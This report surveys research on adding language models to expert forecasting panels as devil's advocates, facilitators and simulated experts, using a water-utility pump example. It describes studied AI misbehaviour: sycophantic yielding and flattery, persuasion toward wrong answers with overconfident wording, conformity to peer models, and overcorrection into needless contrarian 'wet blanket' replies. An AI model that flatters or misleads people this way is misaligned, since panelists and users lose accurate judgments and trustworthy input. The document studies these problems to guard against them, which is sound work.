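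A 2001 experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The researchers counted and rated the solutions people came up with, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates. Even an advocate who believed the argument was less stimulating once it was an assignment, which counts against using a model that everyone knows has been told to object. However, the experiment did not measure the accuracy of numerical estimates, which is what a panel needs.

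In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people rethink their position when they meet someone who really believes something else, and that they can't have a real argument with someone who is pretending. The closest substitute she knows of is a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital, where staff who have chosen a stock spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. A model could write this memo in a minute, but the staff might then miss the benefit of arguing against themselves.

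Human advocates have other weaknesses that a model might avoid. They often argue superficially for points they don't believe, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), and colleagues may resent them for it. A model can argue competently for almost any position and has no career that resentment could damage.

Whether this is enough depends on why dissent works. A model is a poor substitute if dissent works through the dissenter's conviction, but the label matters less if dissent works by bringing up missing information. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) supports the second possibility. A bot added missing arguments to ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare, and the range of arguments grew even when participants knew the bot was an AI.

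### Challenging the majority or a machine

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with GPT-3.5, now long out of date. In 120 groups of two or three, 350 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw one from a statistical model, and then discussed the case with the group. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few prior crimes out of the statistical model's training data. In the experiment, the statistical model was right on 37.5 percent of those cases and 62.5 percent of the others.

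GPT-3.5 challenged either the group's majority or the statistical model's prediction. In one version, it posted three short criticisms at the start. In the other, it followed the discussion and replied only when someone gave a reason for the view it was supposed to challenge. It stayed silent when people asked questions or already disagreed with that view.

Only one of the four combinations, the interactive advocate that challenged the statistical model, made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate (p = 0.047). With four combinations tested, one result at that level could easily be luck. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of cases the statistical model had been trained on, not from those where it was least reliable.

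Challenging the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were not creative or persuasive enough, or that the challenge hurt people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. People may also find it easier to abandon a machine's prediction than their own. If so, an organizer who shows panelists a model's estimate could benefit more from an advocate that challenges that estimate than from one that challenges the panelists' own estimates.

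The most accurate groups were also the least satisfied. Their members rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. Some groups ignored the advocate when it repeated itself or asked about facts that weren't in the defendant's file.

### Speaking up in front of seniors

A junior panelist who disagrees with three senior ones may keep quiet. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested whether a model's objections would make it easier for the junior to speak up. They put 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and had each group choose a candidate for promotion and a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors toward the safe option and the junior toward the ambitious one. The seniors would decide whether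 the junior got a bonus, although everyone ultimately received the same pay.

Each group did one task without AI and one with GPT-4o, which objected after every eight messages. One part of the system summarized the majority's view, another wrote a polite question challenging it, and a third blocked objections too similar to earlier ones. The model was meant to keep the junior member from being the only one disagreeing, not to speak for them.

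| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to speak | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |

The increases in satisfaction were statistically significant, but those in safety were not. With only 12 juniors, the experiment could have missed a real improvement in safety. It can't show that decisions improved, because neither task had a right answer. One senior found the objections useful at first but increasingly ignored them.

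The obvious next step is to let the model pass on the junior's own objections. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 24 groups in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. In half the groups, the junior could send private messages to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with objections it had generated itself. The seniors didn't know about this channel.

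Giving juniors a private channel to the model backfired. Their average rating for safety was 3.17 with the channel, compared with 4.25 without AI, and they felt more marginalized. Some seniors dismissed the messages because they came from an AI, so the juniors watched the group ignore their arguments. Juniors also had to wait for the model's next turn before their point appeared. Across the whole study, seniors got their way in about 80 percent of decisions.

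The other 12 groups got only the model's own objections, as in 2025. Their juniors' scores match those from 2025 so closely that the groups appear to be the same ones, so the 2026 study does not independently confirm the gain in satisfaction.

Anonymity in a Delphi or IDEA panel is a simpler protection, because the other panelists can't tell a junior panelist's reason from anyone else's and can't dismiss it as the machine's.

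### When the objection is false

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model argues for a wrong answer. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including some forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading successfully. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. People working alone got 70.2 percent right.

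| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how a devil's advocate would affect accuracy. If an argument can only change the mind of someone who would otherwise have given the opposite answer, Claude won over about 41 percent of the people who would have been wrong (12.2 of 29.8) and misled about 22 percent of those who would have been right (15.1 of 70.2). Claude was therefore more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. But a devil's advocate that opposed everyone's answer would be arguing against the truth 70 percent of the time, and accuracy would fall from 70 to about 67 percent. At these rates, opposing everyone helps only if more than about a third of people start out wrong.

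This calculation may be too pessimistic for a panel, where experts can check claims and the organizer can tell the model to ask questions instead of trying to win. It may also be too optimistic, because newer models could argue better for false answers as well as true ones.

Other experiments also found that well-argued cases often move people's judgments in the wrong direction. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), reasons written by a model made people rate even implausible answers to commonsense questions as more plausible. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that a model's counterarguments could reverse people's judgments on moral dilemmas, especially when they had little confidence in their first answer. If this also holds for estimates, the least certain panelists will change theirs most, whether or not the objection is sound.

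Tone seems to matter too. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", than the human persuaders did. Liu and colleagues found that people were more likely to go along with messages containing such words. This is only a correlation, but an organizer loses nothing by banning them from the advocate's messages.

Choosing an advocate by how many panelists it persuades risks choosing an inaccurate one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Simple rules against making things up may help. Córdova and colleagues, for example, told the devil's advocate in their hiring experiment not to make up ratings for the candidates. But those ratings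 came from a fixed list, whereas checking claims about aging pumps would require someone to look up the source.

False objections also reduce the model's credibility. In the quiz, Claude's influence started about 13 percentage points above the human persuaders' and fell by about one point per question, mostly because people increasingly resisted its arguments for wrong answers. After confidently rejecting a false argument, people followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Human persuaders saw no such drop after their false arguments were rejected.

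A model that has to object on a schedule, such as after every eight messages, will sometimes have no good objection to make, and panelists may then ignore it when it does. On an IDEA panel, the natural time to object is between the first and second private estimates, when there is a view to challenge and panelists can still act on the objection. No experiment seems to have compared this timing with others on a panel.

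### Arguing both sides

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided argument. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Some then questioned Claude Opus 4.5 as it argued for one statement, which was equally likely to be true or false. Others read a debate between two copies of the model, one arguing for each statement.

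Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with the debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with the one-sided case. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. With only 80 to 90 people in each group, the difference between their final scores could also be luck. Still, the result fits the quiz experiment, in which people who heard only one side did well or badly depending on whether that side was right. In an exploratory analysis, *Confirmation bias* likewise found that seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model's own guess was wrong.

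The researchers also combined people's separate answers into group decisions, using a vote weighted by confidence. These decisions were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent after it. In groups that went on to discuss the debate, the discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after. This favors IDEA's approach of ending with private estimates and averaging them.

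Simulated experts may benefit less. When models judged the debates without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but most others did not improve significantly, and one small model got much worse.

Arguing both sides is especially important when a panel estimates probabilities. An estimate of 20 percent could be too low or too high, but an advocate that interprets it as "probably not" will naturally argue that the event will happen. If it does this on every question about a rare event, it will push the panel's estimates up toward 50 percent. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that avoids this by having the model first make the strongest case for a high probability, then attack that case and argue for a low one. Another prompt in the paper has the model write the cruxes, the uncertain points on which the forecast depends, as neutral factual questions.

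### A panel converging on 20 percent

Suppose the water utility's panel also estimates the chance that more than 50 of the 1,000 pumps will fail next year. The panelists' private estimates range from 15 to 25 percent and average 20 percent. They all give the same reason, which is that failures passed 50 in two of the last ten years.

A good objection would be that none of those years included a batch of 60 pumps past its rated life. If 35 other pumps fail, as in a normal year, only 16 failures in the batch would push the total past 50. The model should then ask what the latest inspection of the batch found. It should also make the case for a lower number, perhaps by asking whether the utility has improved its maintenance since the two bad years. It should not suggest 45 percent, because that number could become an anchor.

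A bad objection would be an unsourced claim that pumps past their rated life fail three times as often. It would sound just as expert and might be true, but the panelists shouldn't use it until someone has checked it.

Suppose the inspection found worn bearings, and the panelists judge this finding twice as likely in a year with more than 50 failures as in any other year. An estimate of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. The finding doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which warrants a revision to about 33 percent. A revision to 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2, would be justified only if the finding were six times as likely in a year with that many failures.

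If the panel instead learns that the utility has already replaced the batch, the estimates should return to about 20 percent. If they stay at 33 percent, the panelists are still following an argument whose factual basis no longer holds. To detect this, the facilitator needs each panelist's private estimates from before and after the objection, and a record of which fact changed their mind.

The number of failures next year won't show whether the revision was right. Even if 33 percent is correct, there is a two-in-three chance of 50 or fewer failures, in which case the original 20 percent will get the better Brier score. It would take about 200 independent questions like this one to clearly distinguish the advantage of 33 percent from luck. Most expert panels have only ten or twenty seed questions, so checking the facts behind a revision is more informative than waiting for the outcome.

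## Do models flatter panelists or give in to them?

Language models flatter people and give in to them, but some current models rarely abandon a correct answer. How often a model gives in depends on how people word the challenge and how confident the model was in its first answer. The evidence comes from quizzes, moral dilemmas and chats with individual users. No study seems to have measured sycophancy on a real expert panel, so organizers have to infer how it would affect each of the three roles.

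### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train an assistant partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant to give answers that this model rates higher. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, many rounds of adjustment can make the assistant agree routinely.

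In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence for this explanation. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of approval. But no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

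Newer work suggests that training on approval is only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After training on example conversations, but before any training on approval, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after approval training. Approval training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three sets of human preferences, the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

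Commercial assistants are much larger and their training is mostly secret, so the causes may differ for them. Developers' other choices also matter. Many organizers would want a friendly facilitator, but *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that friendliness can have the drawbacks named in its title.

### How often do current models give in?

Researchers mostly measure three behaviors: dropping a correct answer when someone challenges it, echoing a view the user has stated, and giving undue praise. To measure echoing, the warmth study compares a model's answers to each question with and without a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that the model gets wrong both times cancel out, leaving only the errors that the opinion caused.

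Tests of whether models give in to challenges need a similar comparison, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without a challenge about 760,000 times on 11 commercial models. In their main test, a model judged whether someone's action in a short moral dilemma was wrong. The user then either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly questioned the answer without offering another. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, four of the models switched when challenged than when not.

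| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers under either kind of challenge. A model's rank on one kind was almost no guide to its rank on the other, so an organizer who tests only with "Are you sure?" could pick a model that gives in as soon as a panelist states a number.

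Models also switched far more often on dilemmas where their own repeated answers had been split. The stated opinion's effect was about 40 points larger there than on dilemmas where a model always gave the same answer. This is worrying for expert panels, which exist to answer uncertain questions. But yes-or-no answers exaggerate the problem, since a model that is 51 percent sure needs only a slight reason to switch. On a panel, asking the model for a probability and measuring how far it moves is more informative.

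*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) can show how much accuracy a model loses, unlike the moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answers. It uses problems in statics, the engineering study of forces in structures at rest. Each model receives a student's correct solution and a message from the student insisting that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work 96.5 percent of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 90.5 percent. On problems that the commercial models had solved by themselves, they rejected the correct solution 12.4 percent of the time overall, with rates ranging from 1.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

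An appeal to authority may have a stronger effect. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, ChatGPT gave up an estimated 52.1 percent of its correct diagnoses when the prompt paired a wrong diagnosis with an authoritative cue. Panel discussions contain many such cues because panelists are chosen for their expertise.

### When is it right to change an answer?

To be useful in a discussion, a model must be able to change its estimate. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which the model drops a correct answer although the user has given no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence.

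The same challenge can make a model drop correct answers and correct wrong ones, so the rate of dropped answers doesn't show whether challenging a model does harm. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and a challenge makes it drop a tenth of its correct answers. This lowers its accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the model breaks even only if it also corrects 40 percent of its wrong answers. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, dropping a tenth of its correct answers lowers accuracy by 9.5 points, while correcting every mistake would raise it by only 5. If the rates at which models change right and wrong answers stay the same, empty challenges therefore do more harm as models become more accurate.

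*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model had too little room in its reply to finish reasoning, giving in and self-correction rose and fell together. With enough room, they no longer did, and self-correction became the larger effect. An organizer who limits replies to a sentence or two may therefore be making the model more sycophantic.

Pressure from other models looks more harmful. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which peers who agreed on a wrong answer hurt a model more than peers who agreed on the right answer helped it. This may not conflict with *Room to Reconsider*, since "Are you sure?" prompts a model to reconsider the question, while a peer's answer gives it something to copy.

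Organizers can check for this before a panel meets by telling the model "I think it's more like 60 pumps" in one conversation and "an inspection found worn bearings in the old batch" in another. The estimate should move much more in the second conversation. If it moves equally far in both, the model is responding to pressure and not to the evidence.

### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model either to endorse the person's behavior or to disapprove of it.

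After talking to the endorsing model, people rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale for being in the right, and half a point lower for willingness to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. People also rated the endorsing model's answers as better and trusted the model more.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they measure only the difference between endorsement and disapproval. Part of the effect may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

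*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, that measured certainty directly. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people had a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate some people's views on gun control and to question other people's. A third group used it without special instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Everyone who discussed gun control rated their attitude and their certainty before and after the chat.

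The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and new topics (abortion, immigration and healthcare). Across the experiments, validating chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones had the opposite effects. People nevertheless saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and flattery separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only expressed agreement or disagreement. The one-sided facts caused most of the changes in extremity and certainty, while expressing agreement mainly made the chat more enjoyable.

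### Narrower ranges without new information

Neither study asked for numerical ranges, and after a chat, engineers may be less certain of their views on pumps than voters are of theirs on guns. But if agreement makes panelists more certain, their ranges would become too narrow even if their best guesses stayed the same.

In the water utility example, Birch gave a range of 30 to 60 pumps with 50 percent confidence, and the analyst widened it to an 80 percent range of 24 to 72. Suppose a model tells Birch that the estimate is well supported, and Birch raises the confidence to 80 percent. The analyst would then leave the range at 30 to 60, which is more than a third narrower than 24 to 72, even though Birch has no new information about the pumps.

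If a well-calibrated panelist's 90 percent ranges shrink by a quarter and her errors follow a bell curve, the ranges will contain the true value only 78 percent of the time. For a more typical expert, whose 90 percent ranges contain the true value half the time, the same change would lower that share to 39 percent.

This would be hard to notice on a typical set of seed questions. With 20 questions, the well-calibrated panelist would go from two misses to about four, the same number that gave the hydrologist a respectable calibration score of 0.62. Organizers can detect the change more easily by comparing each panelist's ranges before and after contact with the model and asking what new information justified any narrowing.

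### A facilitator that takes sides

A sycophantic facilitator could praise the dominant view or tone down an objection in its summary. Sharma and colleagues found that early assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when users said they had written it or liked it. A comment such as "most of us are comfortable with 35" gives a facilitator a similar hint before it summarizes the reasons.

Banning compliments would solve only part of the problem. In the Rathje experiments, one-sided facts raised people's certainty more than validation did, so a dry summary with four reasons for 35 pumps and none for 50 could do more harm than "great point". Panelists may take even a balanced summary as approval, as participants did with Cheng and colleagues' neutral replies. The facilitator should therefore list the reasons for a higher and a lower number alongside the leading estimate, and state that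 the summary doesn't endorse any estimate.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with an example that suggests a test for facilitators. A chatbot will probably agree with someone who asks whether movies are getting longer or it just seems that way, and also with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. An organizer can have the facilitator summarize the same reasons twice, once with a note that the panel leans toward 35 and once with a note that it leans toward 50. If the summaries favor different reasons, the note has influenced them.

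### Simulated experts in the second round

A simulated expert faces the most direct pressure when it sees the other experts' estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, the differences between personas nearly disappeared after the mediator's summary, even though Lorenz and Fritz kept the summary anonymous.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how support from peers affects a model's resistance to a wrong answer. Each model saw answers from seven peers, and the study varied how many gave the wrong answer and how many agreed with the model. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer.

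| Allies among the seven peers | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Medium models (7–14 billion) | Large models (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In classic experiments on human conformity, a single ally freed people from much of the pressure to conform. The small and medium models mostly resisted the wrong answer only when it was close to losing its majority. On a panel, this would make them poor at defending a lone outlier, who is sometimes the only one who read the question correctly. Large models conformed less to begin with, and each ally reduced their conformity further.

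*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that most of the measured conformity remains when the prompt doesn't attribute the wrong answer to anyone, so not all of it is due to social pressure. The model may be reacting to the presence of an answer in its prompt, much as it does to a numerical anchor.

Models don't always settle on an average of their starting answers either. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), three agents repeatedly revised their probabilities after seeing a neighbor's answer. In one medical case, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose above every agent's starting value, which averaging can't produce.

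A panel is sometimes right to end up outside the range of its members' first estimates. If two forecasters start from even odds and each reaches 70 percent on separate evidence, combining the evidence should take them to about 84 percent. But five personas run on one base model with the same briefing have no separate evidence to combine. If their estimates start between 15 and 25 percent and end at 35, the organizer should find out which argument moved them and check it.

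A second round may be worse than none for such a panel. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when each rechecked its own work alone than when they debated without guidance. An organizer who wants a second round could ask each simulated expert to look for mistakes in its own answer, without showing it the panel's average.

The first estimates are worth keeping in any case. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. The final estimate can therefore hide a disagreement that the first one would have shown.

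### A devil's advocate that backs down

A devil's advocate has to keep objecting while confident experts say it is wrong, which is close to what happens in *TrussTutor-Bench*. Rates there range from 1.6 to 25.5 percent, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. An advocate that drops its objection after one dismissive reply could be worse than no advocate, because the panel will believe its view has survived a challenge.

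Prompts can weaken an advocate's objection before anyone replies. Lee and colleagues told their advocate to start by expressing agreement with the others, and Córdova and colleagues told theirs to challenge the consensus "gently but clearly". Politeness may keep people listening, but an opening such as "I agree that 35 is reasonable" endorses the panel's view without justification.

A missing objection doesn't always mean the model gave in. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with assigned outlooks debated and drafted constitutions. The views of one extreme persona, the Hegemon, appeared in the debate but not in the final text. The study concluded that the persona had failed from the start rather than yielded to social pressure. Organizers should therefore check whether the advocate objects in its first message, before anyone has replied.

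The advocate also needs a rule for when to concede. It should concede when shown a record that the utility has replaced the batch, but not when simply told "that batch is fine." If the advocate states its reason for conceding, the organizer can check it.

### Hiding names and collecting estimates first

Delphi and IDEA hide who gave which answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) does the same for models by removing the labels that show which answers are a model's own and which are its peers'. This prevents the model from deferring to a peer or favoring itself because of the label, but the model can still follow the majority's number.

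Hiding names and titles should help more when the model reads human panelists' reasons, because the authoritative cue strongly affected ChatGPT's diagnoses. Labeling the model's own messages as AI-generated protects people less. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants rated the supposed AI lower, but its endorsement influenced them just as much.

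*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion. A facilitator's software could turn "I think it's 60" into "what would make it as high as 60?" before a simulated expert sees it, though someone should test whether this helps.

Collecting a private estimate first gives the organizer a record, but it does little to keep a model from giving in to other opinions. Huang and Zhang compared models that had written out their reasons with models that had given only a verdict. Writing out reasons reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by just 3.1 percentage points on average. Filler text about having thought carefully, with no argument in it, produced much of the same reduction. On arithmetic problems, a written derivation could make a model more likely to keep a wrong answer as well as a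 right one.

### Telling a model to disagree

One mild instruction is that models may keep their estimates. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* told its forecasters not to feel obligated to update, and asked them to explain any change and its size. Nobody seems to have tested how much these instructions help, but they are easy to reuse.

Better evidence supports instructing a model to challenge people, since the challenging chatbots in the Rathje experiments made people less certain. That would help the many experts whose ranges are too narrow. But it will also make panelists who are right less certain, and panelists who see the model as biased may stop listening to it.

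Overcorrection is a risk for simulated experts too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* warns that methods which stop a model from yielding to empty pushback can also make it less likely to accept evidence. Such a model would look independent in round two but ignore Dogwood's information about the aging pumps. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, its term for going too far in the other direction.

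The same problem affects benchmarks. A model that contradicted every student would get a perfect score on the *TrussTutor-Bench* test of correct work. An organizer should therefore also test the model with a panelist who challenges a wrong answer with good evidence.

### Training against sycophancy

Organizers who use models with downloadable weights can also change the model itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy. For sycophancy, they worked on the roughly 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Nearly all their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

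The best method also reduced sycophancy on a test the agents had never seen, in which a user keeps pushing a false assumption over several turns. It worked on a larger model too. In later runs on sycophancy alone, the full system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

The paper also shows how training can avoid making a model contrarian. The best method for reducing a related fault, stating falsehoods under pressure, used pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

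Training may have made the models worse at following instructions. For each of the ten faults, scores on following instructions fell with the method that worked best against it, and the check for lost abilities would have missed a drop of less than about 11 percentage points. This matters for panels because less flattery would not make up for a facilitator failing to keep its own estimate out of the discussion.

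## Does adding language models narrow a panel's range of views?

Language models add much less variety to a panel than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions. People who consult the same model can also move toward the same answer, which may make each person more accurate but the group's average less accurate. There is plenty of evidence that models share mistakes, but little evidence about this effect on people, and none of it comes from an expert panel.

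### How many panelists is a panel worth?

Averaging helps because errors cancel. If one panelist's estimate is 10 pumps too high and another's is 10 too low, their average is right, but if both are 10 too high, so is the average. The correlation of errors, r, measures how closely two panelists' errors are related across many questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

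Suppose a panel has n equally accurate members and every pair has the same r. The variance of the average's error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single member. With m independent members it would be 1/m times, so the panel is worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members. This is its effective size. With r = 0.6, five panelists count as about 1.5 and fifty as about 1.6. Even a million would count as less than 1.67, which is 1/r.

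The same arithmetic applies when models join a panel of people. Suppose the errors of five people correlate at 0.2 with one another and with a model's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds. Suppose also that errors correlate at 0.6 between different models and at 0.9 between copies of one model, and that all panelists are equally accurate and count equally.

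| Panel | Effective size |
|---|---|
| Five people | 2.8 |
| Five people and one model | 3.0 |
| Five people and five different models | 2.8 |
| Five people and five copies of one model | 2.4 |

Adding one model helps the panel a little, but adding five copies of it makes the panel worse than having no model, because the copies take half the weight while contributing little more than one opinion. Giving the copies a single shared vote avoids this loss. If the model's errors had a correlation above about 0.3 with the people's errors, even one model would lower the panel's effective size, though it could still be worth adding if it were more accurate than the people.

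### The same mistakes on the same questions

The values of 0.6 and 0.9 are realistic for some models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports similar values from 2.5 million answers that 15 models gave to 529 Fermi questions. These questions ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up directly, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At those correlations, thirty answers from the same model count as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models count as 1.65.

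Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent, because the answers scattered around the wrong number. If they had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This pattern explains about a sixth of the error that a model's answers have in common, and the cause of the rest is unknown. The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so leading models might do better.

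But leading models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. An organizer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

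These agreement rates are not values of r, so they can't go into the formula. A third test by Kim and colleagues gives a figure closer to r. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rated a résumé too low, every model's rating of it would look too high.

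Forecasting has a similar complication, because errors can be correlated simply because events are unpredictable. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of models with that correlation.) But part of the 0.77 reflects how unpredictable the events were. Even two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 70 percent chance will have identical "errors", whether or not it happens. A human panelist would share that part of the correlation too.

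Correlated errors aren't unique to language models either. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, a 2025 study of the models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States, found one cluster of 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 count as about 1.1 independent models. The study also found that the official combined forecast's error was about 66 percent of the baseline's, far higher than it would have been if the models' errors had been independent.

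### Do models give the same reasons and ideas?

A panel also needs members who think of different possibilities, such as different ways a pump could fail. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on which two models were compared.

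Those figures look dramatic next to the paper's baseline of 0.1 to 0.2, which comes from answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be similar. They picked out pairs of the original answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8.

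The criticism shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In a new test of 15 recent models by Schaeffer and colleagues, 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time involved a river.

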